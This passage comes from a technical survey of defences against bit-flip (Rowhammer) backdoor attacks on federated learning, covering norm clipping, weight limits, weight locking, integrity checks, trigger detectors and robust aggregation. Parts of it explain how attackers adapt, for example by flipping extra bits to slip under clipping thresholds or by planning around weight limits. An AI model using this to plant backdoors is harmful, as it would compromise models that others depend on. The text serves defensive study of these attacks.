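A tight clipping threshold also shrinks honest clients' changes. *FTA* (2023) reports that these changes have a typical norm of 0.3 for clients learning to classify clothing and 1.2 for those learning handwritten characters. A threshold of 0.25 would shrink the first group's changes slightly but cut the second group's to about a fifth. In a test with 1,000 clients per round, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop its backdoor also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

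A server could instead set the threshold from the updates it receives. *FTA*, a paper mainly about a new attack, tested a rule that discards the largest and smallest updates in each round and uses the average norm of the rest as the threshold. If honest changes had a norm of 0.3, this rule would shrink the change caused by the victim's ten flips to about a tenth of its size. The rule looks promising against CoBF, but nobody appears to have tested it on bit flips.

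### How an attacker could respond to clipping

Vuillod and colleagues also designed a version of CoBF for an attacker who can guess τ. When one flip would change a weight by more than τ, this attacker flips other bits of the same weight to make the change smaller. For example, flipping the place-value-4 bit raises a weight from 0.064 to 1.024. Also flipping the place-value-2 bit from 1 to 0 lowers it to 0.256, so the weight changes by 0.19 instead of 0.96.

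This adaptive attack defeated clipping at most of the thresholds tested. At the lowest threshold, 0.25, it took longer, and its success rate levelled off at about 80% for a while. The algorithm limits each weight's change separately, so ten changes of just under 0.25 can still have a combined norm of 0.79, and the server would scale them down to about a third of their size.

The adaptive version needs about four times as many flips, which would be roughly 660 for ResNet-18. It also needs several flips in one weight during the same participation, which breaks the one-flip-per-page rule. In the example above, the two flips even go in opposite directions. Vuillod and colleagues therefore consider the adaptive version unrealistic with Rowhammer.

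That may be too reassuring, because an attacker could keep to one flip per weight and allow for clipping in the forecast. Each participation would then move the weight less. In the example with τ = 1, the weight would need about 14 participations instead of five. If all 36 weights in ResNet-18 behaved this way, the attack would take about 50 participations instead of 19. The attacker would have to know the clipping threshold and the size of the victim's honest changes, and fine-tuning would have longer to change the chosen bits. A higher learning rate would make this slower attack harder, so it should work well alongside clipping. Nobody has published a test of the two together.

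### Limits on weight values

Clipping limits how much a client can change the model in one round, but many small changes can still add up to a very unusual weight. Limiting the weights themselves addresses this directly. Cai and colleagues tested such a limit against DeepVenom by resetting any weight that went above the largest or below the smallest value in its layer of the pretrained model.

| Model and task | Trigger alone, no limits | Original attack, no limits | Original attack with limits | Adapted attack with limits |
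|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 18.0% | 98.8% (19 flips) | 17.7% | 91.3% (52 flips) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 46.6% | 97.8% (15 flips) | 61.7% | 92.2% (46 flips) |

Average success fell to 39.7%. For VGG-16, it fell to the level reached with the trigger alone, so the limits seem to have removed the flips' entire effect. But the attacker could regain most of the lost success by applying the same limits to the substitute models while planning the attack. The new plan changed more weights by smaller amounts and needed about three times as many flips.

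The limits should also interfere with CoBF, whose flips tend to push weights outside their layer's usual range. If the largest weight in a layer were 0.5, a chain with a target of 1.024 could get only about halfway. A server could apply the limits to the averaged model after each round without seeing any client's update. If CoBF's attacker also needed three times as many intended flips, the number for ResNet-18 would rise from 36 to about 110. Each chain would be shorter because its target would be closer, but the attacker would need suitable memory cells for many more weights. Testing the limits in a federation would be simple, but no one seems to have published such a test.

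*CRFL* (2021) clips the shared model's parameters and adds noise to them during training, then smooths the finished model's predictions. This lets it certify conditions under which a backdoored model gives the same predictions as a clean one. Clipping would probably do little against CoBF because it limits the norm of the whole model, and adding 0.96 to each of 36 weights would raise a norm of 33 to only about 33.5. The noise and smoothing would have to provide most of the protection.

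### Locking the most important weights

WBP's search tends to pick a small number of influential weights, so Cai and colleagues tested what would happen if the victim protected the 1,000 most critical ones. The victim could do this with error-correcting codes in software or with a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor whose memory the hardware protects from tampering. They assumed that the protection worked and did not build it.

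WBP's success rate fell to 3.9% on ResNet-18 and 1.8% on DenseNet-121. On VGG-16 and EfficientNet, it fell by only about 30%, so the attack still worked most of the time. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since VGG-16 is the largest of the four, with 138 million weights, and EfficientNet is the smallest, with 5 million. The useful flips in those two models may be spread over more weights.

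Locking would add little overhead if 1,000 weights were enough, but the results don't show how many weights need to be locked in each model. The defender also has to predict which weights the attacker will target. An attacker who knew the locked set could search among the remaining millions, as DeepVenom's attacker did when faced with weight limits. CoBF might be more sensitive to locking because it needs a chain of flips for each weight, and locking one weight would make its whole chain useless.

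### Integrity checks during training

Defences against bit flips already exist for finished models. Aegis adds small classifiers inside a network to detect abnormal intermediate values, and NeuroPots steers attackers towards protected trap weights. Cai and colleagues point out that neither can be applied directly while training is changing the weights. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) protects models compiled into standalone programs. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) criticises existing defences for covering only particular attacks and platforms, and proposes a more general one. Applying these defences to a finished federated model would be too late, because the backdoor would already be in the weights.

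A client could still check its weights during training. Before the first step, it can compare the downloaded model with a checksum from the server. Training then changes the weights, so the client would need to calculate a new checksum after every update and verify it immediately before the next one. If it verified the checksum too early, a bit could flip between the check and the update, and the new checksum would include the altered weight. Checking every weight at every step would slow training down, but checking a locked set of 1,000 would take little time.

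A simpler check at the end of the round could catch most of CoBF's flips. With plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, a weight can move by 0.96 in 78 steps only if its gradient (the slope that training follows) averages about 12 in the same direction, which would be extraordinary in normal fine-tuning. The client could refuse to send any weight that had moved too far, or cap its change. With a cap of 0.01 and five clients per round, the victim could raise a shared weight by at most 0.002 per participation, so raising it from 0.064 to 0.924 would take at least 430 participations. The new last layer may need larger changes, but the client could exempt it because CoBF attacks the pretrained layers.

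These checks suit CoBF unusually well because its victim is an honest client that would run them, whereas a malicious client would skip them. There appears to be no published test of such checks against bit flips in a federation.

### Looking for the backdoor afterwards

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class of a finished model. It detected only 7.1% of the VGG-16 models that Cai and colleagues had backdoored with WBP. They think this is because it looks for triggers tied to a particular class, while WBP's attacker doesn't choose one. That explanation is incomplete, since the traffic-sign models put all of WBP's triggered images in a single class anyway.

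K-Arm, a newer detector, did better but misdescribed what it found:

| Model | Detected | Misclassification K-Arm reported | Actual effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Yes | Class 6 to class 5 | All classes to class 38 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | Class 17 to class 14 | All classes to class 16 |
| DenseNet-121 | Yes | Class 5 to class 2 | All classes to class 2 |
| EfficientNet | No | None | All classes to class 21 |

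K-Arm identified the correct target class only for DenseNet-121. The paper doesn't report how often K-Arm flags clean models, so the other two detections may be coincidences. Road signs can look alike, so even in a clean model a detector may find a small pattern that makes the model mistake one sign for another.

Vuillod and colleagues did not test detectors on CoBF. Its trigger and bit flips come from WBP's method, so Neural Cleanse might also have trouble detecting it.

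Further training on clean data barely weakened the backdoors of DeepVenom and WBP, and Cai and colleagues warn that training for too long can make a model overfit. Filtering the deployed model's inputs is more promising, because the trigger still has to appear in an input. Cai and colleagues accept that such filters might catch their triggers, but expect that an attacker could switch to less conspicuous ones.

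### Aggregation rules that ignore outliers

Instead of simply averaging updates, a server can use a rule that gives unusual ones less influence. The median takes the middle value of each weight. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each weight (the top and bottom 20% in *DOPA*, 2025) before averaging the rest. Krum compares whole updates and keeps only the one closest to its nearest neighbours.

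No study appears to have tested any of these rules against CoBF. Dao and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 against malicious clients who poison their data. The figures are success rates:

| Server rule | Fixed patch, repeated attack | IBA, repeated attack | Fixed patch, one round with scaled updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.2% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 100.0% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
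| Krum | 5.1% | 100.0% | 75.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The median and trimmed mean did not stop repeated poisoning, which Dao and colleagues attribute to the poisoned updates differing only slightly from honest ones. In contrast, CoBF makes very large changes to very few weights, and only on one client. Suppose five clients return 0.062, 0.063, 0.064, 0.066 and a flipped value of 1.024 for one weight. The average is 0.256, but the median and the trimmed mean are both about 0.064.

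The flipped value can still raise the median slightly, by about the gap between two honest values. If that gap were 0.001, the attacker would need to participate about 860 times to reach 0.924, even if honest training did nothing to reverse the change. Both rules should therefore work much better against CoBF than against data poisoning.

A rule that ignores a change from only one client will also ignore a genuine change that only one hospital's data support, such as one that helps the model recognise a rare disease. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) describe this as a general difficulty in securing federated learning, because a good model has to learn from rare data.

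Small federations have fewer distinct aggregation rules to choose from. With four clients, the median is the average of the two middle values, and so is a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end. In a four-client federation for predicting wear in aircraft engines, *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) found that a backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time with plain averaging, 49.8% with either of these rules and 6.4% with Krum.

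Krum also did well on language models. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) reports that it kept backdoor success close to 0 as long as clean clients were in the majority. Krum failed in Dao and colleagues' one-round test because several scaled-up malicious updates resembled one another. That problem would not arise with CoBF, which has a single victim.

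Whether Krum would exclude that victim depends on how similar the honest clients' updates are. If honest updates had norms of 0.3 and pointed in unrelated directions, they would be about 0.4 apart, while the victim's ten flips would put its update about 3.1 away from the others. Krum would easily reject it. If differences in the clients' data kept honest updates 10 apart, the flips would increase the victim's distance only to about 10.4, and Krum might choose it. This would be worse than with averaging, because the victim's update would become the shared model undiluted, and up to ten weights would reach their targets the first time the victim participated.

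### When the server cannot see single updates

All these aggregation rules, in their usual form, require the server to see each client's update. Secure aggregation prevents this to protect privacy. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (Zheng, Lai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which clients send only obscured updates, but the server can still combine them.

The server could detect some effects of CoBF. With five clients, the first flip moves the shared weight from 0.064 to 0.256, a jump that is visible in the average. With 100 clients, the weight would rise by only 0.01, which would be harder to distinguish from ordinary training. Even if the server detected the jump, it could not identify the client responsible.

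Norm clipping can still work if each client clips its own update before masking it. Because a malicious client might ignore the limit, Lycklama and colleagues studied how to enforce such limits efficiently. CoBF's victim would stay within the limit without enforcement if it clipped its update after the last bit flip of the round.

Trusted hardware could protect both the weights and the checks on them. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020) proposes using Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment, to handle faulty updates while keeping them private. It assumes that clients are honest but may suffer hardware errors, which describes CoBF's victim well, but the proposal was not tested against an attacker who chooses the errors. The hardware would have to protect the integrity of the weights in memory, because CoBF's victim would pass a check that only proved to the server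 that the client was running the correct program.
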